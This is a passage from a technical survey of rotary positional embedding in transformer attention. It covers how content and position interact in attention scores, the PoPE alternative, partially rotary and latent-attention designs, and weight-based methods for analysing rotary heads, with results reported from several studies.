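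$$\mu_Q\, \mu_K \cos\big(n\theta_k - (\phi_K - \phi_Q)\big) .$$

All four of these numbers come from the tokens, so content also determines the offset of the peak, $(\phi_K - \phi_Q)/\theta_k$. For the query "bark", whose arrow has length 1.41 and angle 45 degrees, the three keys give:

| Key token | Product of lengths | Key's lead over the query | Offset of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dogs" | 2 | 0° | 0 |
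| "bark" | 1.41 | 45° | 0.8 |
| "only" | 1.41 | 135° | 2.4 |

When a token's meaning changes the angle, it also changes the distance at which the token attracts the most attention. The same change in angle shifts this distance much more in pairs that rotate slowly. A change of 0.1 radians moves the peak by a tenth of a token in a pair that rotates at 1 radian per token, but by 1,000 tokens in one that rotates at 0.0001 radians per token. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues think this is why rotary models fail on texts longer than those they were trained on, since the effect of these shifts in the slowest pairs appears only when the context grows.

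*LLM Biases* (2026) faces the same difficulty in a separate analysis, because the exact rotary score depends on lengths and angles specific to each token. It isolates a positional effect by comparing identical keys at two distances, and presents this as an approximation, not a general description of trained rotary models.

### The apostrophe head

The head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token when it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token, seems to clearly combine content and position. Its score cannot be exactly separable, because Gemma 7B rotates every pair of dimensions and the head responds to content. It is harder to establish how far the score departs from a separable one.

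An apostrophe at the previous position scores about 7 and the start token about 2, while Barbero and colleagues put everything else between roughly 0 and −12. For a fixed query token, a separable score would satisfy

$$s(\text{apostrophe}, 1) + s(\text{word}, n) = s(\text{apostrophe}, n) + s(\text{word}, 1) .$$

If content and position are separable, an ordinary word further back must score below −7, because the first term is 7 and both terms on the right are negative. A single such word scoring −3 would rule out separability by a wide margin. Barbero and colleagues report the range of the scores but not which tokens score near zero, so their numbers are not enough to determine whether content and position are separable.

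A separable head could produce much the same attention pattern if the start token takes the attention when there is no match, as in the earlier example with a learned distance bias. Suppose its content scores are 2 for the start token, −1 for an apostrophe and −9 for any other token, and that it adds 8 at offset 1 and nothing elsewhere:

| Key | One step back | Further back |
|---|---|---|
| Apostrophe | 7 | −1 |
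| Other word | −1 | −9 |
| Start token | 10 | 2 |

An apostrophe receives about 99 percent of the attention when it is the previous token. When the previous token is another word and no apostrophe appears further back, the start token receives about 95 percent. Looking for one character at one distance therefore doesn't require rotary coupling.

Another way to classify a head is to shuffle the tokens of a text and see how its attention changes. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) calls a head positional if its attention stays at the same places and symbolic if it moves with the tokens. It also calculates both scores for each rotary frequency separately, and finds that fast frequencies tended to behave positionally and slow ones symbolically. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) applies the same scores to a 12-layer rotary model with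 one head per layer. The scores identify heads that depend mainly on one kind of information, but they can't show whether a mixed head is separable, because they depend only on attention. The apostrophe head and its separable imitation, for example, would score about the same.

### Two synthetic tasks

*Deconstructing Positional Information* argues that coupling content and position is useful. It divides positional schemes into additive ones, such as absolute vectors, T5 and ALiBi, and multiplicative ones, of which rotary embedding is the main example. An additive scheme adds a table of offset-dependent values to the content scores, while a multiplicative scheme, in this account, multiplies the scores by such a table, entry by entry.

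The description of rotary attention is simplified. It uses one factor per offset for the whole score, but each coordinate pair has its own cosine.

To compare the schemes, the researchers trained small models, with six layers of 16 heads, on sequences of up to 128 tokens. In one task, each sequence contained two special words and the model had to classify the distance between them. In the other, it had to count how often any of 20 special words occurred, wherever they were. They also tested latent attention, DeepSeek's design, in which each head has a rotated and an unrotated part. The table shows accuracy in percent:

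| Scheme | Distance between two words | Counting words |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 92.64 | 69.43 |
| NoPE | 3.51 | 77.69 |
| Latent attention | 88.34 | 97.41 |

Among the ordinary schemes, rotary did best on the distance task and absolute position vectors came second. ALiBi struggled, and T5-style biases and NoPE failed. ALiBi did worst on the counting task. The paper's discussion describes rotary's counting performance as close to that of the schemes without a strong positional bias, but rotary scored eight points below NoPE in the paper's table.

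The distance task favours rotary embedding, but an additive head could in principle solve it. A head at the later special word could attend to the earlier one less the further back it is, and the distance could then be computed from the amount of attention in later layers. The failure of T5-style biases therefore shows only that these models did not learn such a solution in training.

The latent attention result is also hard to attribute to the unrotated part alone. NoPE has no rotation and still scored 20 points lower at counting, so something else in the latent design must have helped. The latent attention model also compresses its queries and keys and arranges its heads differently.

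### Positional work in a single head

Only the rotary model trained on distances depends on a single first-layer head, and removing that head reduces accuracy by about 60 percent. The researchers call this a single-head deposit pattern. They found it in both the six-layer and eight-layer versions, but not in NoPE models or in rotary models trained to count.

They then changed the model in several ways to see what the pattern depends on. Adding absolute position vectors to the input spread the work more evenly across heads in the first layer, but the concentration reappeared in deeper layers. Applying rotary encoding to only one or two heads, and no positional encoding to the others, kept accuracy close to its best. In these models, the most important head was sometimes in the second or third layer. With latent attention, no single head was indispensable.

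The last test was whether models keep using the position vectors added to the token embeddings. In the model with only absolute position vectors, subtracting them at any layer did more damage than subtracting random vectors of the same length. In the model that also had rotary embedding, this was no longer true after the second layer. Rotary models apparently come to rely on the rotation inside each head instead.

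The researchers argue that rotary training inherently produces the concentration. Under idealized assumptions, they prove that a small early lead for one head grows exponentially as the learning signal passes back through the layers. Their contrasting result for ALiBi is weaker because it covers only a specially constructed set of examples, for which the signal cancels.

This experiment shows that a single rotary head can be enough to measure a distance in a small model trained on one task. It doesn't show how often processing language requires such measurements or how a large model divides them among its heads. Large pretrained models have many heads that attend mainly to the previous token, so the small model may have concentrated the measurement in one head because its task contains only one relation. The mechanism was also narrow, since rotary models trained to sum several distances failed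 on sequences longer than those in training, even with almost perfect training accuracy.

### Removing the interaction with PoPE

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues take the opposite view of coupling and propose a scheme, PoPE, that stops content from moving the peaks. It treats each coordinate of the query and key as a length instead of grouping coordinates into pairs. A function called softplus makes every length positive, and position alone determines the angles:

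$$s(n) = \sum_{c=1}^{d} \sigma(q_c)\, \sigma(k_c) \cos(n\theta_c - \delta_c) , \qquad \sigma(x) = \ln(1 + e^x) .$$

Here $q_c$ and $k_c$ are single coordinates, so a head with $d$ coordinates has $d$ frequencies instead of $d/2$. The shift $\delta_c$ is a learned constant, the same for all tokens. In a previous-token head, each $\delta_c$ can equal $\theta_c$, which makes all the waves peak one step back. If every $\delta_c$ is zero, any given query and key score highest at offset zero, because all lengths are positive.

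PoPE is still not additively separable, because each wave multiplies a content factor by a distance factor. With frequencies of 1 and 0.01 and no learned shifts, the "bark" head would score "dogs" above "only" by 2.1 at offset 0, 1.5 at offset 1 and 0.3 at offset 2, but below it by 0.5 at offset 3. Content no longer moves the peak of any one wave, but it still determines each wave's amplitude, so the ranking of two tokens can change with distance.

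To test the scheme, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues designed a task called Indirect Indexing. The model sees a string of 20 to 40 different letters, then one of those letters and a shift between −15 and 15, and has to name the letter at that distance from the given one. It must find a letter by its identity wherever it occurs, and then another by its position whatever it is. They trained eight-layer models on a million examples, with three random starting points for each scheme:

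| Scheme | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Sinusoidal vectors | 1.9 |
| Learned position vectors | 10.1 |
| Rotary | 11.2 |
| ALiBi in half the heads | 27.4 |
| Rotary on half the coordinates | 28.5 |
| PoPE | 94.8 |

Rotary attention has trouble with this task, but separability can't be the whole explanation, because ALiBi gives separable scores in the first layer and still reached only 27 percent. PoPE may benefit from its many frequencies with stable peaks, which ALiBi's linear penalty lacks.

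The gains are much smaller on natural data. Loss, which measures prediction error, fell from 0.508 to 0.489 on Bach chorales, from 1.501 to 1.486 on piano performances and from 4.217 to 4.152 on the human genome. On web text, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues measured perplexity for models of three sizes, and for two of them they also replaced softplus with ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero:

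| Scheme | 124M parameters | 253M | 774M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 21.55 | 18.88 | 15.85 |
| PoPE | 21.33 | 18.55 | 15.45 |
| PoPE with ReLU | 21.55 | 18.90 | not tested |

PoPE's perplexity is 1 to 2.5 percent lower than rotary's. The ReLU version also stops content from moving the peaks, but performs no better than rotary embedding. Removing the interaction was therefore not enough to improve these models. ReLU may itself hurt performance, since a coordinate receives no gradient from examples where its input is negative.

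PoPE's advantage was clearest on long texts. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues trained models on sequences of 1,024 tokens and tested them on book passages of up to 10,240. The rotary models, especially the larger ones, became much worse on longer passages, while PoPE stayed largely stable without further training. PoPE also did better than YaRN, a method that adjusts rotary frequencies and retrains briefly on longer texts. However, PoPE needs extra computation, an estimated 6 percent per layer for the largest model at 1,024 tokens and 17 percent at 4,096.

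With PoPE, peaks no longer vary from token to token, which helps weight-based analysis. But PoPE applies softplus between the weight matrices, so no matrix $W(n)$ gives the score at offset $n$. In the first layer, one can still compute softplus for each token in the vocabulary and build a table of scores for every offset. Eigenvalue tests and composition measures no longer apply to the score because they rely on multiplying matrices.

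### Designs with unrotated parts

Many current models apply rotary embedding to only some coordinates or layers. The rest use an ordinary query-key matrix.

In a partially rotary head, let $W_{Q,u}$ and $W_{K,u}$ be the rows of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ that produce the unrotated coordinates. The score is

$$s_{ij} = x_i^T\, W_{Q,u}^T W_{K,u}\, x_j + x_i^T\, W_r(n)\, x_j ,$$

where $W_r(n)$ covers the rotated coordinates. The first matrix is fixed, so a single vocabulary table or singular value decomposition describes it at all distances. Such a head can also be exactly separable while still responding to content, which a fully rotary head cannot. It only has to use the same rotated arrows for every token and express all differences in content through the unrotated coordinates. Nothing in the design forces it to do this.

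The share of a head's coordinates that is rotated varies widely between models. *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (Khan, Gummadi and colleagues, 2026) lists 25 percent for GPT-NeoX, Pythia and Qwen3-Next, 40 percent for Phi-2, 50 percent for Nemotron-4 340B and 100 percent for the Llama series. A head in Pythia-1B has 256 coordinates, of which 64 are rotated, so its fixed matrix can have a rank of up to 192. Analysing that model with the full $W_{QK}$ includes the 64 rotated coordinates at the wrong angle for every offset except zero.

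Latent attention makes the same division with separate matrices. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model that compresses each token into a short vector, which it stores and later expands into values and unrotated keys. A separate key, with matching queries, carries the rotary embedding, and the head adds the two scores. For the unrotated part, the fixed query-key matrix is the product of the compression and expansion matrices on the query and key sides, apart from any normalization between them. Leaving this part unrotated also lets the model fold the key expansion into the query and compare the result directly with the stored vector. Both this shortcut and weight-based analysis require a matrix that is the same at every offset.

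Other models divide the handling of content and position between layers or heads. Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, name Jamba, Kimi K3 and SWAN-GPT as models whose full-attention layers can do without rotary embedding.

| Design | Part with a fixed query-key matrix |
|---|---|
| Fully rotary | None |
| Partially rotary | The unrotated coordinates of each head |
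| Latent attention | The queries and keys made from compressed vectors |
| Mixed rotary and NoPE | The NoPE layers or heads |
| PoPE | None |

A NoPE layer's attention scores may still depend on position even though its matrix is fixed, because earlier rotary layers may have added positional information to the vectors it compares.

### Which tasks benefit from coupling

A single head needs coupling to match different words at different distances, as in the rule for "dogs" and "cats". A model without coupling could instead use a separate head for each word. Rotary embedding lets one head replace several, which matters more in a small model than in one with thousands of heads.

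*Retrieval and competition* (2026) traces how a protein model predicts methionine, the amino acid that usually begins a protein, at the first position. One head, L6H8, attends to the start token using a query that needs both content from earlier layers and the correct rotation. Without rotation, the circuit still predicted methionine at the first position but also predicted it everywhere else, so the rotation suppresses the prediction inside the protein. The circuit therefore needs position as well as content, though a distance penalty on the start token might have served the same purpose.

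Coupling content and position hurts a head that must find something at any distance, because a content match that works at one offset can fail at another. Indirect Indexing and the long-text tests both show this problem. The counting task is weaker evidence of it, since rotary embedding did worse than NoPE but ALiBi did worse still.

Ordinary language modelling seems to need rotation in only a small fraction of the coordinates. Khan and colleagues trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. Rotating 10 percent of the coordinates or more gave nearly the same final loss as rotating all of them, while NoPE models and models with only two rotated coordinates per head ended with a higher loss. With training texts of 8,192 tokens, the 10 percent models began to do slightly worse than those with more rotation. Some NoPE runs also became unstable, but normalizing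 the queries and keys prevented this.

Completely separating the content and position scores also appears to reduce performance only slightly in small encoders. Lequeu and colleagues' model, which adds separate content and position scores, performed close to a rotary encoder on standard benchmarks. It did better than all the other models compared on 42 of 65 linguistic tests. However, this version still let content and position mix in the feed-forward layers. When Lequeu and colleagues separated those layers too, the position vectors stopped representing sentences and paragraphs. The model had six layers, and nobody has yet tested the design in a large decoder.

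Using rotary embedding in only some attention heads seems to work better than using it in all or none. Liu and colleagues trained models with 376 and 776 million parameters in which some heads used rotary embedding and others used no positional encoding (NoPE). Three rotary heads for every NoPE head gave the best results in most cases, both within the training length of 4,096 tokens and beyond it. The NoPE heads were better at attending to relevant tokens but spread their attention widely. The more numerous rotary heads had narrower attention and reduced the noise.

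## Analysing rotary heads from their weights and features

Rotary heads are common in current models, and their attention scores rarely split into a content term and a position term. The weights determine these scores exactly, but through a different matrix $W(n)$ for each offset $n$, and several thousand matrices per head are too many to read. Researchers therefore use smaller representations, each of which leaves out a different part of the computation.

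### One offset or an average

One option is to pick an offset and use its $W(n)$ wherever an ordinary analysis would use $W_{QK}$. Vocabulary tables, singular vectors and composition measures then give correct results for that offset. This works well for a previous-token head, where comparing $W(1)$ with $W(0)$ and $W(2)$ covers most of what matters, but badly for a head that attends across a whole page.

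Averaging over a range of offsets looks like a natural compromise. The score is linear in the matrix, so the average of $N$ matrices gives the average of $N$ scores. But averaging also shrinks the wave from each rotary pair, by the factor

$$\left| \frac{\sin(N\theta_k/2)}{N \sin(\theta_k/2)} \right| .$$

| Frequency (radians per token) | Wave left after averaging 100 offsets | 1,000 offsets |
|---|---|---|
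| 1 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 19% | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 96% | 19% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 96% |

The rotary "bark" head has a single pair that turns by 1 radian per token. Over offsets 1 to 6, almost a full turn, its score for "dogs" ranges from −1.98 to 1.92 but averages −0.09. The averages for "only" and "bark" are 0.03 and −0.06. At offset 3, the head scores "only" 3.1 points above "dogs", but the average matrix shows almost no difference between the three words.

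In a head with both fast and slow pairs, the average can also give the wrong idea of which pair matters. Suppose the score is

$$10 \cos(n - 1) + \cos(0.001\,n) .$$

The first wave makes this a previous-token head, and the second is a weak content match. The score averages 0.96 over offsets 1 to 100, and nearly all of that comes from the weak match because the first wave's positive and negative values mostly cancel. An average is therefore suitable for finding content matches that persist over long distances, but not for finding what a head does at short range. Averaging the squared scores avoids the cancellation but loses their signs.

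### Frequency by frequency

Together, the fixed matrices $A_k$ and $B_k$ give the score at any offset. An analyst can use them to examine which frequencies a head uses and whether it uses their cosine part, $A_k$, or their sine part, $B_k$.

Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, treats the two matrices as the real and imaginary parts of one complex matrix per frequency, apart from a sign. Li deleted the sine part in one previous-token head in each of three rotary models, Pythia-410m, Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3-8B. Induction disappeared in all three. An idealized previous-token head with one fast pair shows why:

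| Offset | Score with both parts | Cosine part only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 5.4 | −2.2 |
| 3 | −4.2 | −5.3 |

Deleting the sine part makes this head attend to the current token. It doesn't change $W_{QK}$, because the $B_k$ do not appear in it. An analysis of $W_{QK}$ alone would therefore give the same result for the working head and the broken one.

These trained heads rely on the sine part, but a model can work without it. Two-layer models that Li trained with a penalty on the sine part still learned induction, though later in training.

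Li also found a trace of rotation in $W_{QK}$ itself. Complex eigenvalues indicate that a matrix turns some directions as well as stretching them. The measure is

$$D = \frac{\sum_r |\mathrm{Im}\,\lambda_r|}{\sum_r |\lambda_r|} ,$$

where $\lambda_r$ are the eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$. Li ranked all heads in seven models by $D$ and looked at the five strongest previous-token heads in each. In the three rotary models, their median rank was between the 79th and 89th percentile. In the four models with learned position vectors or ALiBi, it was between the 14th and 26th. The separation is complete, but seven models are few, and they include only one ALiBi model and one fully rotary one.

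Li suggests that heads in models with learned vectors score low because they match neighbouring position vectors, which needs no rotation. This explanation is doubtful for L4H11 in GPT-2, one of the heads in the sample, because its attention pattern hardly changed when groups of ten positions shared one vector.

An analysis can also combine frequencies with the average queries and keys measured by running the model. If a head's queries all lie close to their mean, and its keys close to theirs, the two means determine the size and starting angle of every wave. *TriAttention* (2026) uses this to predict the distances at which a head attends most strongly. The prediction includes all frequencies and offsets but ignores differences between tokens, so it is useful only for heads where those differences are small.

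### The slow pairs as a content matrix

For heads that match content, one can keep only the pairs that barely turn and add up their cosine parts:

$$W_{\text{slow}} = \sum_{k \ge m} A_k .$$

In Llama-3, the slowest 16 pairs turn by at most 12 degrees over 4,096 tokens, so one matrix describes them well at every offset in that range. Its rank is at most 32, compared with 128 for the whole head.

Wendler tested the idea on a head built by hand. The last of 1,000 random vectors contained a query pattern, and all the others contained the matching key pattern, so a head that ignored position would attend to those others equally. Attention was uneven when the head used all its coordinates, but close to uniform when it used only the few that rotate slowest. Wendler calls this limit a bottleneck, because only a small part of an already narrow head is well suited to matching content.

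Training can produce the same arrangement. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) describes a toy rotary head with three pairs of features that should match at any distance and one pair whose effect depends on position. Training placed the first three feature pairs in slow coordinate pairs and the positional one in a faster coordinate pair. The head's singular vectors still lined up with the features, so a singular value decomposition can be informative in a rotary head that uses different frequencies for position-independent and position-dependent features.

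*Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) saves computation in retrieval heads by using the slow pairs to select promising tokens without a full comparison of queries and keys.

The most detailed evidence that real retrieval heads depend on slow pairs comes from Bayram, whose experiments extend an earlier result by Chiang and Yogatama. Bayram counted a head as a retrieval head if its highest attention fell on a hidden passphrase in more than 10 percent of trials:

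| Model | Rotary base | Retrieval heads | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10,000 | 42 | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 500,000 | 47 | 4.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 500,000 | 87 | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000,000 | 59 | 7.5% |

A larger base evidently does not prevent retrieval heads from forming, though the models also differ in training data and architecture. Removing all the retrieval heads reduced passphrase recall from 100 percent to zero in OLMo-2 and to 58 percent in Qwen2.5. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads had no effect in either model.

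Bayram also varied how many coordinates to set to zero in OLMo-2's 30 strongest retrieval heads. The table gives recall in percent:

| Coordinates removed (of 128) | Slowest | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.5 | 100 |
| 16 | 88.5 | 100 |
| 32 | 17.5 | 98 |
| 48 | 11.5 | 87 |
| 64 | 7 | 37.5 |

$W_{\text{slow}}$ can replace the whole head only if retrieval needs the slow pairs and can do without the others. Removing the fastest 16 coordinates left recall at 100 percent, but this is only partial evidence that the other pairs are dispensable, because those coordinates make up just an eighth of the head.

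The size of the effect depends on how many retrieval heads the experiment covers. In Qwen2.5-14B, removing slow coordinates from 30 percent of the retrieval heads lowered recall by 4.5 points, removing them from half lowered it by 58.5, and removing them from all lowered it by 97.5. A test on a few heads can therefore miss a strong dependence on these coordinates, because the remaining heads still perform the retrieval.

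Heads use slow pairs for more than retrieval. When Bayram removed the slowest 16 coordinates, perplexity on text without a passphrase rose by 0.9 percent in OLMo-2 but by 10 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. A content matrix made from slow pairs may therefore describe several of a head's functions at once.

All four models in the table pair coordinate $k$ with $k + 64$, so the slowest 32 coordinates are 48 to 63 and 112 to 127, counting from zero. Taking the last 32 by mistake would mix the slowest pairs with moderately slow ones and keep only one coordinate from each pair.

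### Moving the rotation into the token vectors

Franco and colleagues keep one matrix per head without approximating the score. Their method for tracing circuits relies on singular vectors, and an earlier version needed a separate matrix for each relative position. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, apply the rotation to the residual-stream vectors instead. In the notation used here,

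$$s_{ij} = (M_i x_i)^T\, W_{QK}\, (N_j x_j) , \qquad M_i = W_Q^{+} R_i W_Q , \quad N_j = W_K^{+} R_j W_K .$$

The pseudoinverse $W_Q^{+}$ turns a query back into a residual-stream vector that would produce it. Multiplying $M_i x_i$ by $W_Q$ therefore gives

$$W_Q W_Q^{+} R_i W_Q x_i = R_i W_Q x_i ,$$

which is the rotated query. The same steps recover the rotated key.

This requires $W_Q W_Q^{+}$ and $W_K W_K^{+}$ to be identity matrices, which is true if no coordinate of the query is a linear combination of the others, and likewise for the key. In practice, the matrices should also be far from violating this condition, because the pseudoinverse would otherwise magnify rounding errors. The usual measure of this is the condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest. Franco and colleagues found condition numbers below 1,000, and usually much lower, in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M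 and Gemma-2 2B. At a condition number of 1,000, 32-bit arithmetic still gives about four correct digits.

For the "bark" head in "only dogs bark", with positions counted from zero, the transformation turns "bark" from $(1, 0)$ into $(-1.33,\ 1.82)$ and "dogs" from $(0, 1)$ into $(1.68,\ -0.30)$. Multiplying these vectors through the original $W_{QK}$ gives 1.08, the correct rotary score at offset 1. If both words were one position later, both vectors would change but the score would still be 1.08.

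The matrix in the middle is the one for offset zero. Its singular vectors are the same at every position, but the residual-stream directions they respond to are different. A query-side singular direction $u$ responds to $M_i^T u$ in the original vectors, which depends on the position and the head. Each token now has a different vector at each position, so multiplying in the vocabulary once no longer gives a table that covers the whole text.

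The vectors also depend on absolute position, although the score depends only on the offset. At position 100,000, a pair that turns by 0.001 radians per token has completed almost 16 turns, even when the head compares two adjacent tokens. Leaving the query alone and applying just the relative rotation to the key avoids this:

$$s_{ij} = x_i^T\, W_{QK}\, \big( W_K^{+} R(-n) W_K\, x_j \big) .$$

The key vector then varies with the offset instead, so the dependence on distance has moved but not disappeared.

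This drawback matters little when explaining attention on a particular prompt. The residual stream is a sum of outputs from earlier components, and the transformation is linear, so the contributions of those components still add up to the exact score. Franco and colleagues project each component's output onto each singular direction and call the result a candidate signal. They then remove the most important signals one by one until the head no longer attends to the chosen token.

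They applied this to sentences that name two people, where the model has to predict which one receives something. Most of the selected signals used only one singular direction. A language model could find a description that distinguished a signal's typical contexts from random ones for 63 percent of signals in GPT-2 Small, 50 percent in Pythia-160M and 31 percent in Gemma-2 2B. The share falls as the proportion of rotated coordinates rises, from none in GPT-2 Small to a quarter in Pythia-160M and all in Gemma-2 2B. However, the models also differ in size and training data, so this does not show that rotation makes signals harder to interpret.

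### Scores as products of features

Singular directions come from one head's weights. Another approach starts from features, directions in the residual stream that often have a recognizable meaning, such as "first name". Researchers find them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use this sum to expand the attention score. If feature $f$ has direction $v_f$ and strength $a_f$ at the query, and feature $g$ has direction $v_g$ and strength $b_g$ at the key, then

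$$s_{ij} = \sum_{f,g} a_f\, b_g\; v_f^T\, W_{QK}\, v_g + \text{terms for biases and reconstruction error} .$$

Sorting the terms by size gives a list of feature pairs that explain why the head attended to a token.

The method has been applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the heads that attend from the second "Aunt" back to "Sally", key features for names in general and for names of aunts or uncles had large terms. Suppressing the aunt-or-uncle features in the keys of these heads made the model predict common names for aunts instead of "Sally".

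An earlier step copies "Aunt" forward to "Sally", which a previous-token head does in the standard account of induction. Here the attention scores came mostly from "first name" features in the query and "title preceding name" features in the key. This looks like a content match, but we can't tell from this prompt whether distance matters too, because only one title appears before "Sally". Kamath and colleagues expect position to matter when a text contains several titled names, since "Sally" should then attend to the nearest title, but they left this question for future work.

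In a footnote, they explain that their formula describes ordinary attention and leaves out the effect of rotary embedding. They expect the method to extend to all common types of attention. For rotary heads, the extension is to replace each product with

$$v_f^T\, W(n)\, v_g .$$

On a given prompt, $n$ is known for every query-key pair, so this requires no approximation. A general claim that two features attract each other is harder to support, because the score for each pair of features now varies with the offset.

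Bushnaq and colleagues calculate such curves for rank-one pieces of the weights instead of features. Each piece of $W_Q$ reads one direction of the residual stream and writes one direction of the query, and the pieces of $W_K$ do the same for the key. The interaction between a query piece and a key piece at offset $n$ is the dot product of the directions they write, with the rotation for that offset applied between them, scaled by the lengths of the directions they read. Its sign also depends on whether the pieces usually respond positively or negatively, so determining it requires running the model on text.

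The second layer of their model has 15 active query pieces and 48 active key pieces, which gives 720 curves per head. One pair is active on nearly all tokens. Its interaction is strongest at short offsets and weak or negative at longer ones, in the layer's main previous-token head and in several others. When they removed this pair's contribution from the scores, attention to recent tokens collapsed in every head where that attention had been substantial. The layer therefore spreads its previous-token behaviour across heads, which an analysis of one head at a time would miss.

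The pieces only approximate the model. With just the pieces judged necessary for each token, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after about a tenth of its training.

Studies of features in larger rotary models handle the rotation in different ways. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, multiply features of Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 by the next layer's $W_Q$ and $W_K$ without applying the rotation. Rotation preserves length, so the length of the resulting query or key is correct at every position and can indicate how strongly a feature takes part in attention. But the dot product of such a query and key gives the score only at offset zero.

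Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, need no dictionary of features. They studied Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B on tasks such as finding the box that contains the jam, in a list of nine objects and their boxes. For each property of interest, they calculated

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[\,q k^T \mid \text{match}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,q k^T \mid \text{no match}\,] ,$$

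where $q$ and $k$ are the query and key. The largest singular vectors of $\Delta C$ give the directions in which the head compares that property. Comparing the objects' places in the list took two or three dimensions, and comparing their identities took nine or ten. Exchanging both sets of coordinates between the keys of two boxes moved most of the attention from one box to the other.

The two properties left part of the score unexplained, and the method finds only properties that the researcher thinks to test. If the keys include their rotation, the dimensions for list order could partly represent distance, because a box's place in a fixed-format list determines roughly how far it is from the question.

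### Predicting induction heads from the weights alone

Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, reduces the whole family $W(n)$ to one number per head. The paper, from November 2026, measures how far the matrix moves from its value at offset zero:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{n \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{\lVert W(n) - W_{QK} \rVert_F^2}{\lVert W_{QK} \rVert_F^2} , \qquad \mathcal{D} = \{1, 2, 4, 8, \dots\} .$$

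Each offset is twice the previous one, up to the context length, so the offsets cover both fast and slow frequencies. Because $\rho$ averages squared sizes, fast waves do not cancel as they do in an average of the matrices. For the "bark" head, the ratio is 0.41 at offset 1 and 2.24 at offset 2. If its pair turned by 0.001 radians per token, both values would be close to one in a million.

A head with $\rho = 0$ has the same scores at all the sampled offsets for any input. Bento expected induction heads to have low values, since they must find a matching token at any distance. To test this, Bento compared $\rho$ with how strongly each head showed induction on repeated random tokens:

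| Model | Rank correlation with induction | Ten strongest induction heads lie within |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | the lowest 14% of $\rho$ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | the lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | the lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | the lowest 30% |

This narrows the search for induction heads but does not identify them. Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads, so the lowest 30 percent still contains about 300 candidates. Bento describes a low $\rho$ as necessary but not sufficient for induction, and the correlations support the claim that it is not sufficient better than the claim that it is necessary. None of the four models has query or key biases, which $\rho$ does not account for.

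Bento also stresses that $\rho$ measures what a head could do with position rather than what it does. The calculation weights all directions in the residual stream equally, including ones that real text rarely uses. In L0H7, the previous-token head in Gemma 7B, potential and actual use differ greatly because the actual queries use only a small part of what the query matrix allows. $\rho$ also changes if $W_{QK}$ contains a component that adds the same amount to every key's score, even though the softmax cancels that component.

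As an application, Bento adjusted the rotary frequencies of Mistral-7B for longer texts with YaRN, either in all heads or only in the half with the highest $\rho$. On texts of 512 tokens, perplexity rose from 7.63 to 19.37 with all heads adjusted and to 12.92 with half adjusted. At 4,096 tokens, it rose from 5.44 to 163 with all heads adjusted and to 130 with half. Adjusting fewer heads may do less damage whichever heads are chosen, so a comparison with a random half is needed to show that $\rho$ selects the right ones.

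## Position information inside the residual stream

The matrices $W(n)$ give a rotary head's exact score for any two residual-stream vectors, but those vectors may themselves depend on position. In a model with rotary embedding, an additive bias or no positional encoding, a token enters the first layer with the same vector at every position. Attention in that layer and later ones can then write position information into the residual stream, even though the encoding scheme adds none directly.

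Researchers often look for position information with a probe, a small separate network trained to predict a token's position from its vector. A successful probe shows that the vector contains position information, but not that the model uses it, because the probe may rely on a by-product that no head or neuron reads. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

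### How the causal mask reveals position

Consider a head that attends equally to every available token. At position $t$, counting from one, the causal mask leaves $t$ tokens, and each receives $1/t$ of the attention. Suppose the text begins with a special start token whose value vector has a 1 in a coordinate where all other tokens have 0. In that coordinate, the head's output is

$$\frac{1}{t}\,(1 + 0 + \dots + 0) = \frac{1}{t} .$$

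The head dilutes the start token by a factor equal to the position, so the output identifies the position:

| Position | Output | Difference from the next position |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

Neighbouring positions become harder to tell apart later in the text, because the difference shrinks with the square of the position.

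The proof by Kazemnejad and colleagues that NoPE layers can express distance starts from such a head. In their construction, every token embedding contains a constant 1. $W_K$ reads only this constant, so all keys are the same and every query attends evenly. The head writes $1/t$ into an unused coordinate, and a sufficiently wide feed-forward layer turns it into $t$. A later layer's head can then include $(1, -i)$ in its query and $(j, 1)$ in its key. Their dot product is $j - i = -n$, which is ALiBi's distance penalty with a slope of 1.

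A distance bias changes the dilution but does not always prevent it. With equal content scores, an ALiBi head with slope 1/256 gives the first token 0.8 percent of its attention at position 100, compared with 1 percent for a head without a bias. A head with slope 1/2 gives it almost none.

### A text of identical tokens

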